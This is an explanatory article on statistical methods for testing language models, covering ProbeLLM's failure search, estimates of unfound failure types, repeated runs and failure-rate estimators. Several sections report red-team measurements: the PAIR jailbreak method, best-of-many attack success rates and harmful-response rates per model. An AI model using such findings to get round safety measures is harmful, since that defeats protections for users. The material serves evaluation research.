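ProbeLLM, built by Huang, Jiang and colleagues, applies clustering to language models and generates its own tests. It starts with questions from an existing benchmark. A model with web search and Python then writes new questions and works out the correct answers. In the main experiments this model was GPT-5.2, which also judged whether the tested model's answers matched the reference answers. ProbeLLM uses only questions with a definite answer to make these verdicts more reliable.

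The search builds two trees in which each node is a question it has already tried. The Macro tree is meant to find new weaknesses, so the program groups the earlier questions by topic, shows the generator one example from each group, and asks for a question on a different topic. The Micro tree is meant to collect more examples of known weaknesses, so the generator stays on the same topic and makes a small change to an existing question, such as replacing a name or a quantity.

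To decide where to go next, the program gives each node a score:

score = failures / visits + β × √(ln(parent's visits) / visits)

A visit to a node means generating and running one new question from that node or a node below it, and a failure is a visit that produced a wrong answer. The first term raises the score of nodes where the model often fails, and the second raises the score of nodes the search has rarely tried. Suppose β is 0.5 and a parent with 12 visits has two children. One has 6 failures in 10 visits and scores 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.85. The other has 1 failure in 2 visits and scores 0.5 + 0.56 = 1.06, so the search visits it next. The search uses the same rule to choose between the Macro and Micro trees.

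A failure adds the same amount to this score whether it is the first of its kind or the twentieth. Only the Macro instructions direct the search towards variety, and Macro steps made up between 27% and 82% of all steps, depending on the model and benchmark.

When the search ends, GPT-5.2 describes what went wrong in each failure. The program embeds this description together with the question and clusters the embeddings with HDBSCAN, so the clusters reflect the kind of error as well as the topic. A language model then summarizes each cluster from a few typical failures and some from the cluster's edge, each paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. These pairs help it describe where the weakness stops. In one failure mode, a model designing a library database listed authors in their own table but also left an author column in the table of books, so anyone correcting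 a name would have to change it in two places.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues tested 12 models with 100 generated questions for each of five benchmarks, or 500 per model. The models got between 31% and 90% of the questions wrong, depending on the model and benchmark. The average cost was below 10 cents a question, so a full run of 500 would cost less than $50. For Llama 3.1 8B, they compared ProbeLLM with two earlier systems, using GPT-5.2 to write the questions for all three:

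| Source of the first questions | AutoDetect | PAIR | ProbeLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 45% | 35% | 75% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 46% | 38% | 90% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67% | 46% | 86% |
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 38% | 44% | 71% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 56% | 40% | 78% |

These percentages are the share of generated questions that the model got wrong, so they measure failures, not distinct faults. The systems also followed different protocols. Huang, Jiang and colleagues ran PAIR and AutoDetect 200 times each, with at most three rounds of rewriting per question in PAIR and three rounds in total in AutoDetect, and counted low marks from a judge as failures. They describe PAIR, which was designed to get models to break their safety rules, as a reference point more than a competitor. A more informative baseline would have had GPT-5.2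 write 500 questions with the same tools but without the tree search. The paper doesn't include one, so it is hard to tell how much of ProbeLLM's lead comes from the search.

The evidence on variety is better. Llama's failures on the original benchmarks formed 4 clusters averaging 60 failures each, while the failures ProbeLLM found in Llama formed 19 clusters averaging 13. Both sets contain about 240 clustered failures, so the larger number of clusters doesn't simply reflect more failures.

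Other comparisons don't control for this. Across the tested models, the number of clusters rose with the error rate (a correlation of 0.86). Huang, Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that cluster counts measure the diversity of a model's failures. But more failures also give HDBSCAN more points to group, which could produce the same correlation. The count also depends on which model writes the questions. One experiment found 5 modes in GPT-5.2, while runs with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B as question writers each found 10.

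Many failures belonged to no mode. HDBSCAN labeled 37% of ProbeLLM's failures on Llama as noise, compared with 61% for AutoDetect and 77% for PAIR. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share was 50.5%, or about 148 of 293 failures. Some of the failures labeled as noise may be isolated errors, but others may be the only examples found of a real weakness.

To see how much the settings mattered, Huang, Jiang and colleagues varied the minimum cluster size from 3 to 15, along with a second setting that controls how dense a cluster must be. They took every pair of failures that shared a cluster under at least one combination of settings, and measured how often the pair stayed together. For four models, the average was between 55% and 82%. At 55%, a typical pair is separated under almost half the combinations, though the paper concludes that the modes are stable. The average cluster contained between 11 and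 14 failures in the four models for which the paper gives cluster sizes, so a minimum of 15 would remove or merge many clusters. The paper doesn't report how the number of modes changed.

Five people checked samples of the output. They judged 93.6% of the reference answers correct and agreed with GPT-5.2's verdicts every time. When shown four failures from one cluster and one from another, they picked out the odd one 93% of the time, which suggests that the clusters make sense to readers. The 6.4% of reference answers that were wrong matter most for strong models. If a model was marked as failing 31 of 100 questions, but about 6 of those were correct answers marked against a wrong reference, about a fifth of its reported failures would be false.

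### Estimating what remains unfound

ProbeLLM stops when it has used its budget or collected a set number of failures. The tester can't tell from either condition whether more kinds of failure remain. A fault detection rate doesn't help either, because the total number of faults is unknown for generated tests.

If the tests are a random sample, the tester can estimate how likely the next one is to reveal something new. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is:

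chance that the next random test shows a new failure type = types seen exactly once / tests run

Suppose a tester runs 200 random tests and finds 12 failure types, 5 of which appeared only once. The estimate is 5/200 = 2.5%. The other seven types don't enter the formula, however often they appeared.

This works because the order was random, so each of the 200 tests was equally likely to come last. If each test shows at most one failure type, then 5 of the 200 tests show a type that appears nowhere else in the sample. Any of those 5, if it came last, would show a type not seen in the other 199 tests. The chance that the last test shows a new type is therefore 5 in 200.

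The algebra gives the same answer. Let pᵢ be the probability that a random test shows type i. The expected number of types seen exactly once in n tests is the sum of n × pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all types. Dividing by n gives the sum of pᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is the probability that a test shows a type that did not appear in the previous n − 1 tests. With 200 tests, the difference between n and n − 1 is negligible.

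Marcel Böhme brought this reasoning to software testing in *STADS* (2018), which treats testing as species discovery. Each executed test is like an animal an ecologist catches, and each kind of program behaviour is like a species. An ecologist who has caught many species only once has probably missed many others, but if every species has turned up several times, the next animal is unlikely to belong to a new one.

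At a 2.5% chance, the tester can expect about one new type in the next 40 tests, or slightly less, because the chance falls as they find more types. The cut-off in the AdaStop example was one in 20, so a tester with those prices would already have stopped. The estimate doesn't show how many types are left, since there could be one that affects 2.5% of inputs or 25 that affect 0.1% each. It is also rough because it depends on so few types. A different set of 200 random tests could easily have produced two or eight types seen once, which would give an estimate of 1% or 4%.

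The estimate also depends on how the tester groups failures. If a colleague decides that two of the five failures seen once are the same type, only three types seen once remain, and the estimate drops to 1.5%. HDBSCAN causes a worse problem because it never forms a cluster from a single failure. It would label every type seen once as noise, making the estimate zero. Predefined types, such as "undecided → accepted", avoid this problem.

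The formula also fails when earlier results influence the choice of tests, because it assumes that any of the tests could equally well have come last. Suppose that after the 200 random tests, the tester runs ten close variants of each of the five failures whose type was seen only once, as a Micro search might, and they all fail in the same way as the originals. The tester has now run 250 tests and seen every type more than once, so the formula gives 0/250 = 0%. But the tester learned nothing about the rest of the inputs from the variants, and the chance that a random test shows a new type is still about 2.5%. A procedure that avoids earlier failures can make the estimate too high, because it leaves many types with a single example.

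A tester who uses an adaptive procedure can reserve part of the budget for random tests and use only those to estimate how often a random input would reveal a failure type that the adaptive search missed. If 3 of 100 random tests show such a type, the estimate is about 3%. This method doesn't require counting the types seen only once, and it works however the search chose its tests, as long as the tester groups both sets of failures in the same way.

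## Running new inputs or repeating old ones

After a prompt passes, a tester can use the next run to try a new prompt or repeat the same one. The repeated prompt may fail, because a language model's output is usually partly random. With a budget of 1,000 runs, the tester could run 1,000 prompts once each or 200 prompts five times each. The better choice depends on what the tester wants to count.

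### How often a passing prompt can still fail

Let p be the probability that one run of a particular prompt fails. If the runs are independent, the probability that all k of them pass is (1 − p)^k. This is the chance that the tester misses the failure:

| Runs of the prompt | p = 2% | p = 10% | p = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 90% | 70% |
| 5 | 90% | 59% | 17% |
| 20 | 67% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 150 | 5% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

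Five passes are good evidence against a failure that happens 30% of the time, but very weak evidence against one that happens 2% of the time.

Developers can make a model's output less random by lowering its temperature setting, but even at temperature 0, a prompt can fail in some runs and not others. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, cite its finding that an agent's score varied by 2 to 6 percentage points depending on which run was counted, even at temperature 0. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, ran safety prompts 100 times each. About 5.5% of responses failed at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. These rates are averages over prompts, so they include any prompt that failed every time.

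Many prompts give the same result on every run. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems, at a temperature of 0.3 for most models. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems. A single run would have been misleading only on the other 20%. Zhou and colleagues also point out that the runs may not be independent. For instance, if a provider stores a reply and sends it again, five runs contain no more information than one.

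### Three failure rates from the same runs

If a prompt's failure probability p can be anywhere between 0 and 1, "the failure rate" can mean at least three things. The per-run failure rate is the average of p over all prompts. The share of prompts that can fail counts every prompt with p above 0. The one-in-k rate is the share of prompts expected to fail at least once in k runs, which is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all prompts.

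The model gave 0, 1, 5 and 8 bad replies in ten runs of the four invitations from the earlier example. If those proportions are the true values of p, the rates are:

| | Wedding | Retirement dinner | Birthday party | Conference panel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-run failure rate | 0% | 10% | 50% | 80% | 35% |
| At least one failure in 3 runs | 0% | 27% | 88% | 99% | 53% |
| At least one failure in 10 runs | 0% | 65% | 99.9% | almost 100% | 66% |
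| Can fail at all | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 75% |

The one-in-k rate equals the per-run rate when k is 1 and rises towards the share of prompts that can fail as k grows. The per-run rate predicts how many bad emails the product will send if users send these four invitations equally often. The one-in-k rate is more useful if each user sends the same invitation k times, or if one bad reply in k would be serious.

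Research on agents usually describes the same runs in terms of successes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For the birthday party, pass@3 is 88% and pass^3 is 12.5%. The chance of at least one failure in k runs is 1 − pass^k, so a tester looking for failures needs pass^k, since pass@k can be high even when failures are frequent.

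To estimate the one-in-k rate from N recorded runs of a prompt, c of which failed, a tester can use:

chance of at least one failure in k runs = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of N. The formula gives the share of all groups of k recorded runs that contain at least one failure. For the birthday party, 10 of the 120 groups of three runs contain no failure, so the estimate is 92%. Substituting the observed 50% for p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives 88%. This second estimate is too low on average when p comes from a few runs, while the group formula is unbiased.

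*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), which gives the formula for successes, warns against drawing strong conclusions from a count of zero. The wedding invitation passed all ten runs, so for any k up to 10 the estimated chance of failure is 0%, and the estimated standard error is also zero. But a prompt that fails 26% of the time would pass all ten runs about 5% of the time.

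Repeated runs also accumulate failures unrelated to the model. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which ran 507 business tasks 20 times each, counts errors in the connection to the model as failed attempts. If 1% of runs hit this error, a task that the agent otherwise always gets right would have an 18% chance of at least one recorded failure in 20 runs.

### Attack success rates with different numbers of attempts

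Safety testers often report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which some method gets the model to comply. This is a failure rate for the model, and studies may report it for one attempt per request or for hundreds.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for an older one. The new method collected 392 responses to each request and counted a success if the most promising one was harmful, while the older method collected one response per request. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts, so the gap doesn't show that the new method is better.

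A tester can't convert between the one-attempt and many-attempt success rates without results for each request. Suppose model A always complies with 10% of requests and never with the rest, while model B has a 1% chance of complying with any request on each attempt. With one attempt per request, the rates are 10% for A and 1% for B. With 100 attempts, A's rate is still 10%, but B's is 63%. In an experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, the one-attempt rate stayed at about 20% over most temperatures, while the 49-attempt rate rose with temperature. At higher temperatures, more requests had a small chance of success, much as in model B.

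Plain repetition is the right baseline for any method that makes many attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an earlier study and sent each one, unaltered, to a single model 50 times. For 83% of the requests, at least one attempt succeeded. The best of the 17 methods in the earlier study had scored 88% on the same model with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point difference is only a rough guide.

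Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how far the rate can move. They sent 313 harmful requests to five models, with no attempt to disguise them, and counted the requests that produced at least one harmful response:

| Model | One response, with the random choice of words turned off | 10,000 responses at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
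| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The models' ranking also depends on k. Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen 2.5 7B at first, but to more after 1,000 responses per request.

With so many responses, the judge's mistakes matter too. If the judge wrongly called one acceptable response in 10,000 harmful, at random, then 63% of requests that never produced a harmful response would still count as failures. Mistakes that always fell on the same few requests would add far fewer false failures. The figures in the right-hand column are therefore best treated as upper estimates until someone checks the responses behind them.

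### Splitting 1,000 runs

Suppose that 10% of the prompts in a large pool fail with p = 0.3 and the rest never fail. The tester has 1,000 runs and wants to find as many failing prompts as possible. With k runs per prompt, the tester covers 1,000/k prompts, of which a tenth can fail, and catches each of those with probability 1 − 0.7^k:

| Runs per prompt | Prompts tested | Prompts among them that can fail | Chance of catching each one | Failing prompts found |
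|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| 2 | 500 | 50 | 51% | 25.5 |
| 5 | 200 | 20 | 83% | 16.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 97% | 9.7 |

Running each prompt once finds about 30 failing prompts, while using the same budget to run fewer prompts five times each finds about 17. Single runs miss about 70 of the 100 prompts that can fail, but five runs each would leave 800 prompts untested, including about 80 that can fail.

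The result doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. About 30 of the 1,000 runs fail however the tester divides them among prompts, because each run has the same 3% chance of failing on average. Those failures all come from different prompts if each prompt is run once, while repeating prompts means that some come from a prompt that has already failed.

Repeating only the prompts that passed doesn't help either. After one pass, the chance that a prompt can fail at all drops from 10% to 7.2%, so its next run has a 2.2% chance of failing, compared with 3% for a new prompt's first run. After five passes, the next run has only a 0.5% chance of failing.

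The loss from repeating is small when failures are rare. If p were 0.02 instead of 0.3, one run each would find 2 failing prompts and five runs each would find 1.9.

The advice reverses if the score counts failed runs instead of failing prompts. Repeating a prompt that has already failed then scores better than running a new one, because the repeat fails 30% of the time, ten times as often as a new prompt.

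### When repeats are the better choice

The calculation assumes an unlimited supply of free prompts. If the pool has only 200, running each one once uses 200 runs and finds about 6 failing prompts. The other 800 runs can only repeat those prompts, which raises the total to about 17.

A new prompt can also cost more than another run of an old one, because someone has to write it and work out how to judge the result. Suppose preparing a new prompt costs as much as c runs. In the example, two runs per prompt find more failing prompts than one on the same budget if c exceeds p/(1 − p), or 0.43 when p is 0.3. If c is 5, the best choice is four runs per prompt. With a budget worth 1,000 runs, that finds 8.4 failing prompts, compared with 5.0 at one run each. The break-even cost is lower for rarer failures, because a single run is more likely to miss them and waste the cost of the prompt.

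The break-even point is higher if the aim is to measure a model's average score precisely. Zhou and colleagues estimate that, on their programming problems, repeats then become worthwhile when a new problem uses more of the budget than about 3.5 runs. They still recommend running some problems two or three times, because one run of each isn't enough to measure how much the results vary between runs.

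A tester who has repaired a prompt also needs to run it repeatedly. If the prompt used to fail 30% of the time, it would pass a single check 70% of the time even if the repair had done nothing, but it would pass nine in a row only 4% of the time.

Repeats are also necessary for judging whether the model handles a particular prompt reliably, for instance when the verdict depends on a success threshold. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that answered 17 of 27 web-search questions correctly in a single run. Repeated runs suggested that its success rate was above 90% on only about 6 of them. The single run gave the number of correct answers in one attempt, but it couldn't distinguish a question the agent gets right 60% of the time from one it gets right 99% of the time.

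### Predicting which passing prompts will fail later

Repeating every prompt that has passed is expensive, so a tester would like to know which ones are worth it. To test their ranking program, Broadwater and Broadwater ran all 5,694 AIRBench prompts 150 times each, in addition to the first five runs:

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses in 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
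| Unsafe responses in 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe response in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one unsafe response in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |

Going from five runs to 150 barely changed the per-run failure rate, since five runs of 5,694 prompts already give 28,470 responses to average. The number of prompts that failed at least once doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma. Qwen's failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts, with 14% failing within five runs and 27% within 150. If every prompt had the same 7.5% chance of failing on each run, about 32% would have failed within five runs and practically all within 150.

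The ranking program learned only from the results of the first five runs. It combined many small decision trees, and its inputs were an embedding of each prompt's text and 35 simple measurements such as length and readability. To keep the test fair, Broadwater and Broadwater scored each prompt with a version of the program that had not been trained on any prompt with the same intent.

Some simpler rankings did almost as well at picking 10% of the prompts for follow-up:

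| Ranking of the prompts that had passed | Lift for Qwen | Lift for Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Trained program | 2.54 | 1.87 |
| Average similarity to the five most similar prompts that had failed | 2.40 | 1.68 |
| Share of the 20 most similar prompts that had failed | 2.31 | 1.82 |
| Logistic regression, a simpler trained model | 1.63 | 1.54 |

The best similarity ranking found 11 fewer hidden failures than the program for Qwen and one fewer for Gemma. The paper reports no test of whether differences this small could be due to chance. A tester with an embedding model could get most of the benefit without training anything. A smaller experiment with 313 prompts from another benchmark had between 2 and 21 hidden failures in each comparison, too few to confirm the result.

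The judge is a weak point. One of the two researchers labelled 200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the researcher's labels matched those verdicts on 80.0% of the responses. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.598. The researcher agreed with 81% of the failures the judge reported, and the judge caught 76% of the failures the researcher found.

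The judge's random errors also add up over 150 runs. If it wrongly rejected one acceptable response in 1,000, about 14% of prompts that never fail would count as hidden failures. For Qwen, 16% of the prompts that had passed five runs became hidden failures. Some of these may be prompts for which the judge occasionally rejects an acceptable response. The program could have learned to find such prompts, because its training data came from the same judge.

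Even with a good ranking, finding a hidden failure takes far more responses than finding a failure in new prompts. Qwen gives an unsafe response to a random AIRBench prompt 7.5% of the time, so a tester with a supply of similar new prompts would find a failing one about every 13 responses. Each hidden failure took about 370. Stopping each prompt at its first failure would save some responses, but the 292 selected prompts that never failed would still bring the number to about 220 per hidden failure. The follow-up is worthwhile when the tester needs to know whether these particular prompts can fail, for instance because many users will send them.

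### Thompson sampling

A tester can decide after each run what to run next instead of dividing the budget in advance. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested this on 70 scenarios in which an agent running GPT-4o handles requests from an airline's customers. They replayed the outcomes of 824 recorded trials, 6 to 17 per scenario, to compare rules for choosing the next trial.

Each scenario has a fixed impact score for how much a failure would matter. It is 5 if the task involves an irreversible action, 4 if it changes a record and requires payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes, and 1 if the agent only looks something up. The measure for comparing the rules is the impact-weighted failure count, which adds the scenario's impact score every time a trial fails.

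Their main rule is a form of Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing between options with unknown success rates. It keeps a probability distribution for each scenario's failure rate and works as follows:

1. Give every scenario two numbers, a = 1 + its failures so far and b = 1 + its passes so far. These define a beta distribution, a curve over the possible failure rates from 0 to 1. Its mean is a/(a + b), and it gets narrower as results accumulate.
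2. Draw one random failure rate from each scenario's distribution.
3. Multiply each draw by the scenario's impact score.
4. Run the scenario with the highest product, add the result to its count, and return to step 2.

With made-up results and draws, one round might look like this:

| Scenario | Impact | Results so far | Distribution | Draw | Draw × impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel a booking | 5 | 1 failure, 3 passes | Beta(2, 4) | 0.41 | 2.05 |
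| Change a flight and pay the difference | 4 | None | Beta(1, 1) | 0.72 | 2.88 |
| Look up a reservation | 1 | 3 failures | Beta(4, 1) | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The tester runs the flight change next. If it passes, its distribution becomes Beta(1, 2) and its mean falls from 1/2 to 1/3, so the tester is less likely to choose it in the next round. Scenarios with few results still run sometimes, because their distributions are wide and a random draw can be high. The lookup can't score above 1 even if it always fails, so it will rarely run while the other two remain available.

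A contextual version also uses results from similar scenarios. After each trial, it fits a logistic regression to all the results so far, using features such as whether the task involves a payment. It then treats each scenario's predicted failure rate as if it came from two extra trials of that scenario. This gives untested scenarios different starting points instead of the same Beta(1, 1).

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury compare each rule with a perfect selector that knows every recorded result beforehand. (They call it an oracle, but it chooses trials and doesn't judge them.) The table gives each rule's share of the perfect selector's impact-weighted total:

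| Rule | 50 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, each scenario in turn | 24.9% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Highest failure rate so far | 66.5% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Highest failure rate × impact | 82.1% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling | 81.8% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| Contextual Thompson sampling | 86.1% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

At 50 trials, the contextual rule collected 3.5 times the impact-weighted total of uniform allocation. It used 2.8% of its trials on the 24 scenarios that never failed in the recordings, while uniform allocation used 34.2%. But most of the gain doesn't require Thompson sampling. A simpler rule, which chooses the highest product of failure rate and impact and occasionally chooses at random, reached 82.1%. Thompson sampling had its clearest advantage over the simpler rule at 300 and 500 trials.

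### Repeated failures of the same scenario

The impact-weighted count adds the full score again each time the same scenario fails. Ten failures of one booking cancellation are worth 50 points, while one failure in each of ten different paid flight changes is worth 40. A rule that maximises this count should keep running a high-impact scenario once it starts to fail.

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury don't report how many different scenarios failed, but their cost figures can be used to estimate the number of failed trials. At 50 trials, the contextual rule cost $0.067 and found 650 failures per dollar, or about 44 failed trials. Uniform allocation cost $0.098 and found 221 failures per dollar, or about 22 failed trials. Those 22 failures must come from 22 different scenarios, because uniform allocation doesn't repeat any scenario until it has run all 70. The contextual rule's 44 failures could come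 from as few as three scenarios, since some scenarios have up to 17 recorded trials. The contextual rule may therefore have found more failing scenarios than uniform allocation, or far fewer.

By the same figures, the average impact of a failed trial was about 4.9 for the contextual rule and 2.9 for uniform allocation. Nearly all the contextual rule's failures therefore came from scenarios with irreversible actions. This helps a tester who wants to study those scenarios closely. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury caution that finding more failures does not necessarily mean finding more varied ones, and that a scenario with few trials should be treated as unexamined rather than safe.

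A tester who wants to find different problems could count each scenario's impact only at its first failure and then remove the scenario from the draw. In the example above, the ten cancellations would be worth 5 points and the ten flight changes 40.

Kher and colleagues use Thompson sampling to estimate how many prompts have a pass rate above a threshold. Their rule chooses the prompt whose next result should most reduce the uncertainty in that count. Once a prompt is clearly above or below the threshold, more runs of it add little, so the rule chooses other prompts instead of repeating it. A version that uses each distribution's mean instead of a random draw did slightly better. On two agent benchmarks, it needed 43% to 44% fewer runs than giving every prompt the same number of runs.

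On a benchmark of harmful requests, the model refused nearly all of the requests almost every time. Neither version had much advantage at a threshold of 95%, because most prompts needed many runs to confirm that they were above it, which left little to gain from choosing which prompts to run. At thresholds of 80% or lower, a few runs were enough to show which side of the threshold most prompts were on, and the version using means saved 54% to 84% of the budget.

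## Finding failures and estimating the failure rate

Thompson sampling and similar rules run the tests most likely to fail, so the share of their tests that fail overstates θ, the failure rate of the whole pool. Suppose a pool has 1,000 inputs. A score that takes little compute, such as the model's own uncertainty, marks 100 of them as high-risk, and 30 of those fail. Of the other 900 inputs, 18 fail, so θ is 48/1,000, or 4.8%.

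A tester runs 50 random tests from each group. On average, 15 of the high-risk tests and 1 of the others fail, for a total of 16 failures, compared with about 5 in 100 tests drawn at random from the whole pool. But the sample's failure rate of 16% is more than three times the pool's rate θ, because high-risk inputs make up half of the sample and only a tenth of the pool.

Developers' own test sets can have the same bias. OpenAI built its Production Benchmarks around conversations that its existing models handled badly. In the system card for GPT-5.5, its public report on that model's safety, OpenAI warns that the benchmarks' error rates don't represent average use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), also from OpenAI, estimated the rates in real use by using the new model to replay earlier conversations. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed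 by at least half, the replays gave a better estimate than challenging prompts in all four comparisons, and a better estimate than the previous model's rate in 8 of 11.

### Weighting the results

The tester can remove the bias by counting each group according to its size in the pool. This is the stratified estimator:

estimate of θ = sum over all groups of (group size / pool size) × (share of the group's tests that failed)

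In the example, the estimate is 0.1 × 15/50 + 0.9 × 1/50 = 4.8%. Its standard error, a measure of how far the estimate typically falls from θ, is about 1.9 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for 100 random tests. Both figures leave out the correction for drawing without repetition, which lowers each by about 0.1 points. The tester finds three times as many failures as with random testing and gets a slightly better estimate.

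The Horvitz–Thompson estimator extends this to samples in which every input has its own chance of selection. If πᵢ is the probability that the sample includes input i, and the pool has N inputs, then:

estimate of θ = (sum of 1/πᵢ over the failed tests) / N

Here πᵢ is 1/2 for a high-risk input and 1/18 for any other. The 15 failed high-risk tests therefore each represent 2 failures in the pool, and the one other failed test represents 18, so the estimate is 15 × 2 + 1 × 18 = 48. The estimator is unbiased because each failing input in the pool enters the sample with probability πᵢ and adds 1/πᵢ to the sum when it does. It adds 1 on average, so the expected sum is the number of failures in the pool.

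Unbiased estimates can still be far off in a particular sample. Finding one more failure in the group of 900 raises the estimate by 1.8 points, while finding one more high-risk failure raises it by only 0.2. About 35% of the time, the 50 tests from the larger group contain no failures, and the estimate is around 3%. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero for that group. With 15 high-risk failures, the tester would report 3.0% plus or minus 1.3 points, a 95% interval that excludes the true rate.

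A third estimator helps when the size of the sample from each group varies. Suppose the tester decides on each input separately, including it with probability πᵢ, and happens to draw 50 high-risk inputs and 60 others. The weights add up to 50 × 2 + 60 × 18 = 1,180, although the pool has only 1,000 inputs. If every input failed, the Horvitz–Thompson estimate would be 118%. The self-normalised estimator, also called the Hájek estimator, divides by the total weight instead of N:

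estimate of θ = (sum of 1/πᵢ over the failed tests) / (sum of 1/πᵢ over all the tests)

This estimator can never exceed 100%, but it has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. If the tester fixes the number of tests in each group, the weights always add up to N and all three estimators give the same answer.

Importance sampling works for a model's random responses as well as for its inputs. Angell and colleagues sampled harmful responses more often than the model would produce them, then gave them less weight in the estimate. For most requests, 1,000 responses sampled this way gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones.

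### Dividing the budget between groups

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, prove that the stratified estimator is unbiased for any division of the budget fixed in advance, as long as every group gets at least one test. The division does affect the precision. For 100 tests from the example pool:

| High-risk tests | Other tests | Failures found, on average | Standard error, in points |
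|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 4.8 | 2.0 |
| 27 | 73 | 9.6 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 50 | 16 | 1.9 |
| 80 | 20 | 24.4 | 2.9 |
| 95 | 5 | 28.6 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 0 | 30 | No unbiased estimate |

The first row divides the tests in proportion to group size. The second is the most precise division, known as Neyman allocation. It makes the number of tests in each group proportional to:

group size × √(group failure rate × (1 − group failure rate))

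The square root is the standard deviation of a single test's result. It is 0.46 in the high-risk group and 0.14 in the other, so each high-risk input should have about 3.3 times the chance of selection of any other input. The tester can test many more high-risk inputs than this with little loss of precision. With about 60 high-risk tests, the estimate is still as precise as one from 100 random tests, and the tester finds about 19 failures instead of 5. Beyond that, too few tests remain for the 900 other inputs, and the estimate's error rises quickly.

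A real tester doesn't know each group's failure rate and has to guess it from a small first round or from another model's results. If the guess is poor, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased.

The square root is largest when half of a group's inputs fail. A group in which 95% of inputs fail gets the same number of tests per input as one in which 5% fail, because the tester can predict most results in either group. But a test in the first group is nineteen times as likely to find a failure. The groups that should get extra tests are the same for finding failures and for estimating the failure rate only while the failure rates are below 50%.

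### Inputs that the procedure can never select

A tester who runs all 100 high-risk inputs and nothing else learns that 30 of them fail. The other 900 might all pass or all fail, so θ could be anywhere from 3% to 93%. The tester would see the same results from two pools that differ only in how many untested inputs fail, so no estimate can be right on average for both.

Any procedure that tests only the top of a ranked list can't estimate the overall failure rate from its results alone, because inputs below the cut-off have zero probability of being selected. For example, the 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the judging model ranked hardest produced 53 failures. The other 400 tasks could all pass or all fail, so these results alone are compatible with any overall failure rate from 10.6% to 90.6%.

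The tester can fix this by running fewer tests from the top of the list and drawing the others at random from the rest of the list. Suppose the top 50 inputs contain 15 failures, and the tester adds 50 random tests from the remaining 950. The top 50 inputs each have a selection probability of 1, and the others each have a probability of 50/950. The tester finds about 17 failures in total, and the standard error of the estimated failure rate is 2.5 percentage points.

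Selection probabilities are harder to work out when a procedure reacts to earlier results, and practically impossible to work out when a language model writes the tests. In those cases the tester can estimate θ only from reserved random tests, as with missed failure types. Reserving half of a 100-test budget for these tests gives a standard error of 3.0 percentage points.

### When no test fails

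Suppose n random tests all pass. If the failure rate is θ, this happens with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving gives θ ≈ 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. At any higher failure rate, the chance of seeing no failures would be below 5%, so 3/n is an upper bound at 95% confidence. The approximation is good for n above about 30.

| Random tests, all passed | Upper bound on θ |
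|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The bound applies only to failures that the oracle can recognise. If the oracle catches 90% of failures, the bound after 300 passes is 1.1% instead of 1%. Medical researchers use the same rule to bound the rate of side effects, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thorough the detection methods were.

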